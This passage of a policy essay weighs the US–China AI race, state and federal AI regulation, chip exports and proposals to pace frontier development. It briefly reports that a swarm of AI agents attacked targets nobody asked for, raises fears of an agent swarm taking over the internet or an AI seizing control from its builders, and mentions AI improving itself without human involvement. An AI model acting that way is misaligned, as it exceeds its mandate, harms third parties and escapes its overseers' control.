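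3. Rivals fail to stop the project by theft, sabotage or attack.
4. The leader keeps control of its own AI.
5. The leader decides to use its advantage, despite the risks and the deaths it might cause.
6. The leader can then stop every other country from rebuilding its strength, for as long as the domination is meant to last.

If the leader lost control of its AI, the outcome could still be permanent, but the AI would be in charge and the country that built it would have lost as well.

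The assumptions are also in tension. A sudden jump in capability would leave rivals less time to respond, but Katzke and Futerman point out that it would also leave the leader less time to learn to control the system. A slow build-up would be safer for the leader but would give rivals time to copy or attack the work. A leader that took two years to prepare would need a much longer lead than anyone in AI has had since 2023, unless its AI improved so quickly that a follower six months behind could do nothing useful with its own system.

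## The claim that American regulation would hand China a permanent lead

Most American politicians who warn about falling behind China warn about regulation, and they rarely describe anything like conquest. They call the contest a race, which implies a permanent loser. They seldom explain how long China would stay ahead or what would stop the United States from catching up.

David Sacks, the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026, has made this argument most persistently. In June 2026 he argued that the United States could lose to China if it created "an FDA for AI", an agency that would approve AI models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just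 as it's taking off", R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* reports. He also dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", according to The Spectator's transcript.

The White House made the same case in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The preamble quotes President Trump on the need for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", according to Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out ‘Winning the AI Race’ action plan*. The plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy", though it leaves states free to pass "prudent laws".

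### The campaign against state laws

Congress has passed no general law on AI safety, so most of the dispute over regulation has been about state laws. In January 2026 Sacks worried about "1,200 different AI laws in the states", according to Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026). That is roughly the number of AI bills state legislators propose in a year. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 such bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

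Opponents of state AI laws want Congress to override them, which lawyers call preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on such laws. That December, Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its premise is that American companies can win only if they are "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". It created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, and it threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. But a president can't repeal state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June 2026 House proposal to override them by statute for three years.

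The White House has opposed light rules as well as heavy ones. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a bill that would require the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and would allow whistleblowers to sue. In February 2026, the administration wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the state senate.

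The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, so preemption now looks less likely. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Democrat Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, the leading House bill, so that it would override only weaker state laws. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes by the start of December.

### The fear that small rules lead to larger ones

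Someone who accepts that today's rules impose little burden can still oppose them for fear that stricter ones will follow. Once a government has an office that receives safety reports, a later law can let that office reject models, and companies would then have to wait for its decision. A three-month wait for each new model would equal a third to a half of the lead that Sacks describes.

Sacks expects something like this. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) quotes his prediction of a federal department whose approval every frontier model would need, and which would use that power to suppress opinions it dislikes. The approval requirement is plausible. Michigan's senator-elect, Abdul El-Sayed, campaigned for an agency that could inspect AI companies, block releases and order a pause. Senators from both parties have negotiated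 over a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, subject to appeal in federal court.

But states have mostly weakened their recent AI bills and laws. California's governor vetoed a strict bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, a year later. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a lighter one in May 2026.

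Blocking small rules doesn't rule out drastic intervention either. On 12 June 2026 Trump's own Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic, which says it had 90 minutes' warning, couldn't check its users' citizenship, so it cut everyone off. Later that month the administration was still debating how to release the models, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten argues that modest rules could make heavy ones less likely, because governments overreact after a disaster, as they did with aviation after the 11 September 2001 attacks.

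Sacks also seems to object to government control more than to lost time. In September 2026 he wrote that AI companies could slow down without Washington's permission (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*), but a company that slows down voluntarily loses as much time as one that is legally required to.

### What the developer laws require

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and both put the heaviest duties on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. Those companies must:

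- publish a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, and follow it
- publish information about the risks of each new frontier model when they release it
- report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York

California also protects employees who report dangers and requires companies to describe how they protect unreleased model weights from theft. Neither state requires developers to get its approval before releasing a model. A first violation can cost up to $1 million.

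Alexander estimates the cost of such rules from the budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that already test AI models for dangerous abilities. He puts their budgets at about $5 million and $15 million a year. He allows $25 million for a company to do the same work, compared with $25 billion to $75 billion for training GPT-6. Testing would then add at most a thousandth to the cost of training.

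People at AI companies told Alexander that most of the burden would come from delay, staff time and added complexity rather than testing. They suggested a total of 1 per cent of training costs. Alexander added another 1 per cent for the demands he expected next, which were outside audits and a way to verify where chips are. He wrote this in 2025, before senators were discussing a power to block releases, so his list of coming demands is out of date.

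His percentages also depend on very large training budgets. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars, and $25 million of testing is 5 per cent of a $500 million budget. However, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety policies and begun testing for dangerous abilities before any law required it, so the laws create only part of the total work.

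### Converting the cost into days

If training costs 2 per cent more, a company with a fixed budget can afford about 2 per cent less compute. The formula that converts a compute ratio into a lag gives the time lost. The table uses 15-fold yearly growth in effective compute, as before, and the slower end of Alexander's range, in which a tenfold compute advantage is worth two years.

| Compute lost | Delay with 15-fold yearly growth | Delay if a tenfold advantage is worth two years |
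|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3 days | 6 days |
| 10% | 2 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 50% | 3 months | 7 months |

A delay of three to six days is far too small to detect in measurements of the American lead, which are uncertain by a month or more. Even if Alexander's figure is five times too low, the delay would be only a few weeks. Supporters of regulation should worry more about the last row, where ten rules costing 10 per cent each double the cost of training. Alexander concedes that this could tip a close race, and the resulting delay of three to seven months is as long as some estimates of the whole lead.

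Time lost waiting for approval can't be read from the table. If a company needed an official to approve its plan before training, and approval took a month, it would lose a month even if the paperwork were free. A wait before release would slow research less, because the company could use the finished model internally and start on the next one in the meantime. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview six weeks before its launch. The company would still lose sales during the wait, and so have less money for its next model. SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose neither kind of wait.

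Some safety rules might lengthen the lead. California's requirement on securing model weights is also a defence against Chinese spies, and chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle. Nobody has measured these benefits, but they only need to add a few days to the lead to make up for the time lost to regulation.

### Rules on the people who use AI

The cost of Colorado's original law would have been harder to calculate. It applied to institutions, such as employers, schools and hospitals, that used AI to make important decisions about people. They would have had to check their systems for discrimination every year, tell the people affected that they used AI, and let them appeal. As Alexander points out, a large AI company can absorb a fixed cost per model, but a small business that is unsure what the law requires may decide not to use AI.

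Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI law, and the state replaced it before a court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The new law mainly requires notices.

The CCIA, an industry trade group, claims that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Its economist expects $561 billion of that to come from extra tax revenue as businesses adopt AI faster. The estimate deserves little weight because it rests on the trade group's own assumptions about adoption. It also concerns how quickly businesses take up AI, so it is almost no evidence of whether OpenAI or Moonshot will have the better model next year.

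The CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, made a similar point at a December debate described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). He said inconsistent state rules are hardest on small companies, some of which might leave states where compliance is too difficult. That is a good reason for a uniform national standard on the use of AI, but it applies much less to laws like SB 53, which cover only a few very large developers.

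If Ding is right that the spread of a technology matters more than its invention, badly designed rules on users could do more damage than rules on developers. The Trump administration partly agrees, writing in its Action Plan that slow adoption by large organisations was holding AI back more than any shortage of models. It blamed distrust of the technology and complex regulation, among other causes. Rules that made hospitals or banks trust AI more could therefore speed up its use.

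### China's own rules

Sacks's argument also depends on the assumption that regulation doesn't slow China. But China's approval system for chatbots is closer to an FDA for AI than anything in American law is. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. More than 300 services had registered by the end of March 2025.

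Much of the system is censorship, because the rules require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". Under a national standard, companies should test a model on questions it ought to refuse, and it should refuse at least 95 per cent of them. They should also reject any source of training data in which more than 5 per cent of the material is illegal or harmful. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until the end of August, after officials approved it.

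Chinese companies halved their lag behind American ones while these rules were in force. That doesn't show that requiring approval is harmless, because Chinese developers need nothing like a licence to train a model, and the rules exempt models that companies don't offer to the public. The rules delay products more than research and mostly concern political content, so they add little to the cost of building a more capable model.

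China may add rules on dangerous abilities. In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy, says Beijing takes AI risk seriously and plans a lot of regulation, but rejects the idea that China's own progress is the problem. Beijing's support for open-weight models makes such rules hard to apply. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* discusses whether Beijing has any way to catch a dangerous model before a company publishes its weights. If it doesn't, the United States could end up with stricter controls than China on the most dangerous abilities, even though China regulates ordinary chatbots more heavily.

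### Chip sales compared with safety rules

Some of the people who warn that regulation will make America lose the AI race have also supported selling advanced chips to China. Alexander singles out Sacks, who opposed a Biden-era rule that controlled AI chip sales around the world. IFP's projections for 2026 imply that selling advanced Nvidia chips to China would eventually shorten China's lag behind America by about seven months. A safety law that adds 2 per cent to training costs would shorten it by three days.

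The approved sales were smaller than IFP projected. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. If each were as powerful as an H100, they would have added more than 40 per cent to the compute that Epoch AI estimates China had at the end of 2025, worth about seven weeks. None of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since stopped the sales. Congress may go further, since House leaders of both parties want chip restrictions in the annual defence bill.

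Supporters of chip exports reply that sales keep China dependent on American technology. Even if that is true over a decade, the chips would help Chinese companies now, and anyone who thinks every month matters should also consider the time those companies would gain.

### Whether regulation explains Europe's position

Opponents of regulation often cite the European Union, which has strict technology laws and few leading technology companies. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, disputes the connection in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024). She argues instead that European companies have to deal with many national markets and languages, investors have less money for risky start-ups, bankruptcy laws punish failure harshly, and Europe attracts fewer talented immigrants than the United States does.

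The dates support her argument. The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in 2018, when Google was 20 years old and Facebook 14. American companies also have to obey European rules when they sell in Europe, so the rules alone can't explain why those companies are American. Her point about investors fits Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of AI models, which has raised far less money than its American rivals.

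Still, Bradford's evidence doesn't show that regulation is harmless. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found that the privacy law drove about a third of apps out of Google's app shop and roughly halved the number of new ones. The harm fell on makers of consumer products, many of them small companies. That is closer to the effect Alexander feared from Colorado's law than to the effect of a rule on a few frontier developers.

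### How large a lead would be enough

If China's lag grew to two years, opponents of regulation would have a weaker case, but Qian doubts that they would change their minds. Nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough, and she infers from the policies people support that their implicit answer is "the larger, the better". She thinks anxiety about losing sustains this attitude by making people overreact to selective evidence of Chinese strength.

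Data is one of her examples. China's surveillance gives its AI companies less of an advantage than many people assume, because raw data is useful mainly in the first stage of training. In that stage, companies in both countries draw on much the same internet, only about 1.1 per cent of which is in Chinese. The first stage has also become less important. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that its share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute will have fallen from 67 per cent in early 2024 to 7 per cent by late 2026.

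Sacks's public statements fit Qian's description. In June 2025 he said China was perhaps three to six months behind and warned against excessive regulation, as Alexandra Alper reported for Reuters. A year later his estimate was six to nine months, and he drew the same conclusion. When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, he said America was in danger of losing the race and again argued for a hands-off approach, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Still, he could consistently believe that any lead under a year is too small to risk.

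Amodei's answer is more exact. He says democracies can slow down by as much as they lead. By that standard, the size of the lead matters only in relation to the delay a particular rule would cause. The shortest lag Epoch AI measured between 2023 and 2025 was four months, at least 20 times the delay that Alexander's 2 per cent would cause. Rules that doubled the cost of training could have used up the whole four months.

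## What deliberate slowing would do to the American lead

Safety laws like California's delay an AI company by days. Deliberately slowing development would delay it by months, since the purpose is to gain time. Amodei thinks democracies can safely give up only as many months as their companies are ahead.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, uses "pacing" to mean developing AI slowly enough for safety work to keep up. Companies would keep training models but take the time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He gives two reasons for doing this now. First, he says progress has been much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He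 worries that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

His plan starts with evaluators who work inside each company with almost the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Governments would help, because some of this cooperation is legally difficult. Democracies would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments.

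Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability. But the measured American lead is about seven months, or nine counting ChinaTalk's two months for unreleased American models. By his own rule, democracies acting alone could not slow down for as long as he would like. The remaining months would have to come from a larger lead or from China slowing down too.

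It is hard to seek a slowdown from Beijing while trying to push it further behind, as Washington would be doing under Amodei's plan. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures against distillation. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times calling the plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

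### The main proposals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without people, and pacing. He still opposes a full pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

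In IFP's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that the government prepare for pacing but not start it yet. Under their plan, the government would first define the point at which automated AI research becomes dangerous. If a company passed that point, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading existing AI. They are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its risks.

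Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks pacing might slow the United States only slightly overall, or not at all. He puts the American advantage in compute at nine to one and considers it more important than a research lead of a few months. A ninefold advantage is equivalent to a lead of just under ten months, by the formula that converts compute ratios into time and with effective compute growing 15-fold a year. But Parrack expects the advantage to become more valuable as AI improves, because each chip could then run AI researchers, AI workers or, if necessary, military systems. If he is right, companies that slowed their research but kept buying chips would keep the more important advantage.

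ChinaTalk also cites plans by the AI Futures Project and by Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. According to ChinaTalk, many proposals either restrict what companies use to develop AI, such as compute or automated research, or make them wait longer before releasing finished models.

### Whether China would keep its speed

A ChinaTalk article argues that if American companies slowed down, China would slow down too because its companies would have less to follow, whereas the argument against slowing assumes that China would keep its present speed. The article compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who faces less wind by riding close behind another. This "drafting" can include copying American models, using methods that American companies have already tested, reading about new techniques and stealing secrets. Without such help, the article estimates, China would be 13 to 14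 months behind instead of six to seven.

How much this matters depends on how much of China's progress comes from following the United States. In the simple model introduced earlier, the leader is eight points ahead and both sides gain 15 points a year. The table shows how many points ahead the leader would be after halving its own progress to 7.5 points a year. A minus sign means it has fallen behind.

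| Time at half speed | China keeps its speed | China gains 7 points a year without copying | China gains 11 points a year without copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.3 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| 12 months | 0.5 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| 24 months | −7.0 | 1.5 | −1.5 |

If American companies slowed to half speed and China kept its pace, the United States would lose the lead after about 13 months. If China could gain only 7 points a year by itself, it would never catch up, because the American companies would still be slightly faster. If it could gain 11 points a year, it would take the lead after about 18 months. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth.

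In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes, and he particularly doubts that China would push the frontier much further after catching up. The model partly supports this doubt, because China would have nothing left to copy once it caught up.

China's speed is also changing for reasons unrelated to any deliberate American slowing. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented foreign chips make up about a fifth of China's AI compute, but a third of the compute that can train its most advanced models. By the end of 2028, each tenth of the rented compute that the November 2026 rule stops would delay Chinese companies in reaching any given level of compute by a little over a month. The rule would therefore have to stop roughly half of the rented compute to cause the six-month delay in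 the title. The delay in capability would probably be shorter than the delay in compute, because Chinese companies could still copy.

The rule might also stop much less than half. It exempts compute used only for recommending videos or products, which could become a large loophole. It also doesn't yet cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Virginia. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule.

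Chinese companies do expect difficulties. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said its model training would slow and updates would come late. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, but smaller companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot are unprofitable and need new models to attract more money.

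### Limits on compute and automated research

A law that halved the compute American companies could use to develop AI would delay them by about three months if effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the same as a rule that doubled the cost of training. The delay would be about five months if effective compute grows fivefold a year. The formula may understate the delay, because companies with less compute would also run fewer experiments and find better algorithms more slowly.

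A company that halves its compute and then lets it grow at the old rate loses these three to five months only once. A freeze can set it back further. If training compute normally grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, freezing compute for six months loses almost four months of progress, and freezing it for a year loses seven. A one-year freeze could erase the whole measured lead if China kept its pace.

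A company banned from using AI in AI research would also lose more progress the longer the ban lasted. Better algorithms add roughly seven points a year to a company's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If AI has doubled the productivity of research, as some technical workers report, a ban would cut that gain to 3.5 points. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the company would lose three months of progress for every year of the ban. If AI has instead quadrupled productivity, as Anthropic's engineers report, it would lose four and a half months. Both are upper estimates, as are the reported productivity gains they are based on.

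A ChinaTalk article concludes that restrictions of this kind would erase a good part of the American lead but probably not all of it. By these figures, halving compute and banning automated research for a year would together delay American progress by at least six months, which is almost the whole measured lead. The conclusion therefore depends on China slowing down as well, or on American companies having better models than they have released.

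### Holding back finished models

Governments could instead make companies test their models for longer before releasing them. According to a ChinaTalk article, this doesn't count as pacing, because the companies would keep improving their models in private. But it would deprive followers of new models to copy.

If China is now seven months behind the best public American model and nine months behind the best private one, the effect of an extra six-month wait could vary widely depending on how much it sets China back. The table shows the American lead in months.

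| | Now | Longer wait, China unaffected | Longer wait, China loses six months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best American model, public or private | 9 | 9 | 15 |
| Best public American model | 7 | 1 | 7 |

In the last column, the public lead is the same as today, but the true lead is six months longer. ChinaTalk assumes that following the Americans saves China about six months, and expects longer waits to preserve the true lead and possibly widen it. This wouldn't happen at once, because Chinese companies could keep learning from older American models for a while.

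A longer wait before release would also block some copiers that other defences miss. ChinaTalk describes a Chinese grey market of "transfer stations", which resell access to Claude through foreign proxies. Some also sell their users' questions and Claude's answers as training data. The stations can't resell access to a model that nobody outside Anthropic can use.

If a company keeps its best model secret for eight months, a spy who copies the weights at any point in that time can hand a rival a large part of the American lead. The rival would still need a lot of chips to run the stolen model for many users, but far fewer to use it for its own research. Longer delays without better security could therefore make the lead less safe.

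Longer waits before release wouldn't solve Amodei's problem either. He is worried about AI improving itself and agents misbehaving inside companies, and both can happen without a public release.

The wait would cost American companies sales. In the middle column of the table, a customer could buy a Chinese model almost as good as the best American one on sale. ChinaTalk's author accepts that American companies would lose money but thinks Chinese companies wouldn't necessarily get that money.

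### What happened when companies held back models in 2026

American companies held back several models in 2026. Anthropic let only a limited group use Mythos Preview for two months before it sold the public a model of similar strength, and Google restricted Gemini 4 Argon for two weeks.

None of this had a visible effect on the Chinese lag. The lag on Epoch AI's index dipped when Kimi K3 came out in July but was back to about six months by September, and 80,000 Hours put it at six and a half months in December. This is a weak test of slowing, because the waits lasted two months at most and other American companies kept releasing models. But distillers mostly copied Anthropic's weaker models, as one would expect if waiting and better defences reduced copying.

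The lag may have grown by the end of the year. Tom's Hardware reports that in September Mozilla estimated that open-weight models were three to six months behind, and that an Epoch AI comparison put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. By late November the best Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 to Fable 5.2's 65. However, Artificial Analysis had just changed its tests, which lowered Chinese scores slightly, and limits on chips and distillation could also explain a larger gap.

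### If China speeds up

A smaller gap could encourage China to try harder. In the patent-race models, a follower gives up when it is far behind but may speed up when it is close. To speed up, Beijing could, for example, let in the Nvidia H200 chips it has kept out, many of which are said to be in Hong Kong, according to Mint.

Parrack considers the objection that China could also pool its compute. According to the AI Futures Project, Google has about 15 per cent of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek barely 1 per cent, so a single national project could be much larger than any Chinese company. By the earlier calculation, complete pooling would cut the American lead to about five months, or to two months if the leading American company also had to halve its compute.

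There is some evidence that Beijing wouldn't speed up if the Americans slowed down. Astral Codex Ten describes China's strategy as accepting a lag of one or two years in models for about a decade while it learns to make chips and deploys its existing AI in factories, robots and weapons. But China made that plan while it was behind, and might change it if it thought it could take the lead.

### If AI research speeds itself up

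Research feedback could make a pause much more damaging to a lead. In the earlier example, each new model makes its company's research 1.5 times as fast, and the follower is six months behind. If the leader finishes its second model in month 8 and then stops for a year, it finishes its third in month 25, as the follower is finishing its fifth. If research stayed at the same speed, the follower would have only three models when the leader finished its third, and would be working on its fourth.

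The leader ends up six months behind in both cases, but with feedback those six months amount to two models. Amodei's main reason for pacing is that this feedback has begun, so as AI takes over more research, the argument for slowing down becomes stronger and losing the lead becomes more damaging.

This is a reason to slow down before feedback becomes strong. The United States would lose fewer points from a year's delay now than from one later, and would have a better chance of recovering. Slowing early would also leave time for a deal with China before either country's AI could improve itself without people.

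### Keeping the way back open

A former leader needs its staff, chips and money to recover, so a slowdown should preserve as much of each as possible. Fist and colleagues' proposal would preserve more than a general stop, because researchers who moved from risky work to safety would still train and study advanced models. Companies could also keep selling their existing models, which would pay for the work.

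A slowdown would be easier to reverse if companies capped the compute they use for training but kept buying chips. They could then lift the cap quickly, whereas a company that had stopped buying chips might wait months or years for new supplies and data centres. During the slowdown, the chips could run existing models for customers, which would also spread AI through the economy.

A slowdown also needs a rule, stated in advance, for when to end it. If Washington waited until a Chinese model took first place, it would act too late, because a new American model takes months to train. It could end the slowdown when the measured lead fell below, say, four months. The usual measurement uncertainty of a month or two would then be unlikely to hide the loss of the lead, but if the lead were seven months, the slowdown could use up only three of them.

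Evaluators inside American companies could help by comparing China's public models with the best American private ones. But Zvi writes that the companies have so far not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their secrets. Nobody outside China could evaluate Chinese companies' private models, so any threshold would still need a margin for surprises.
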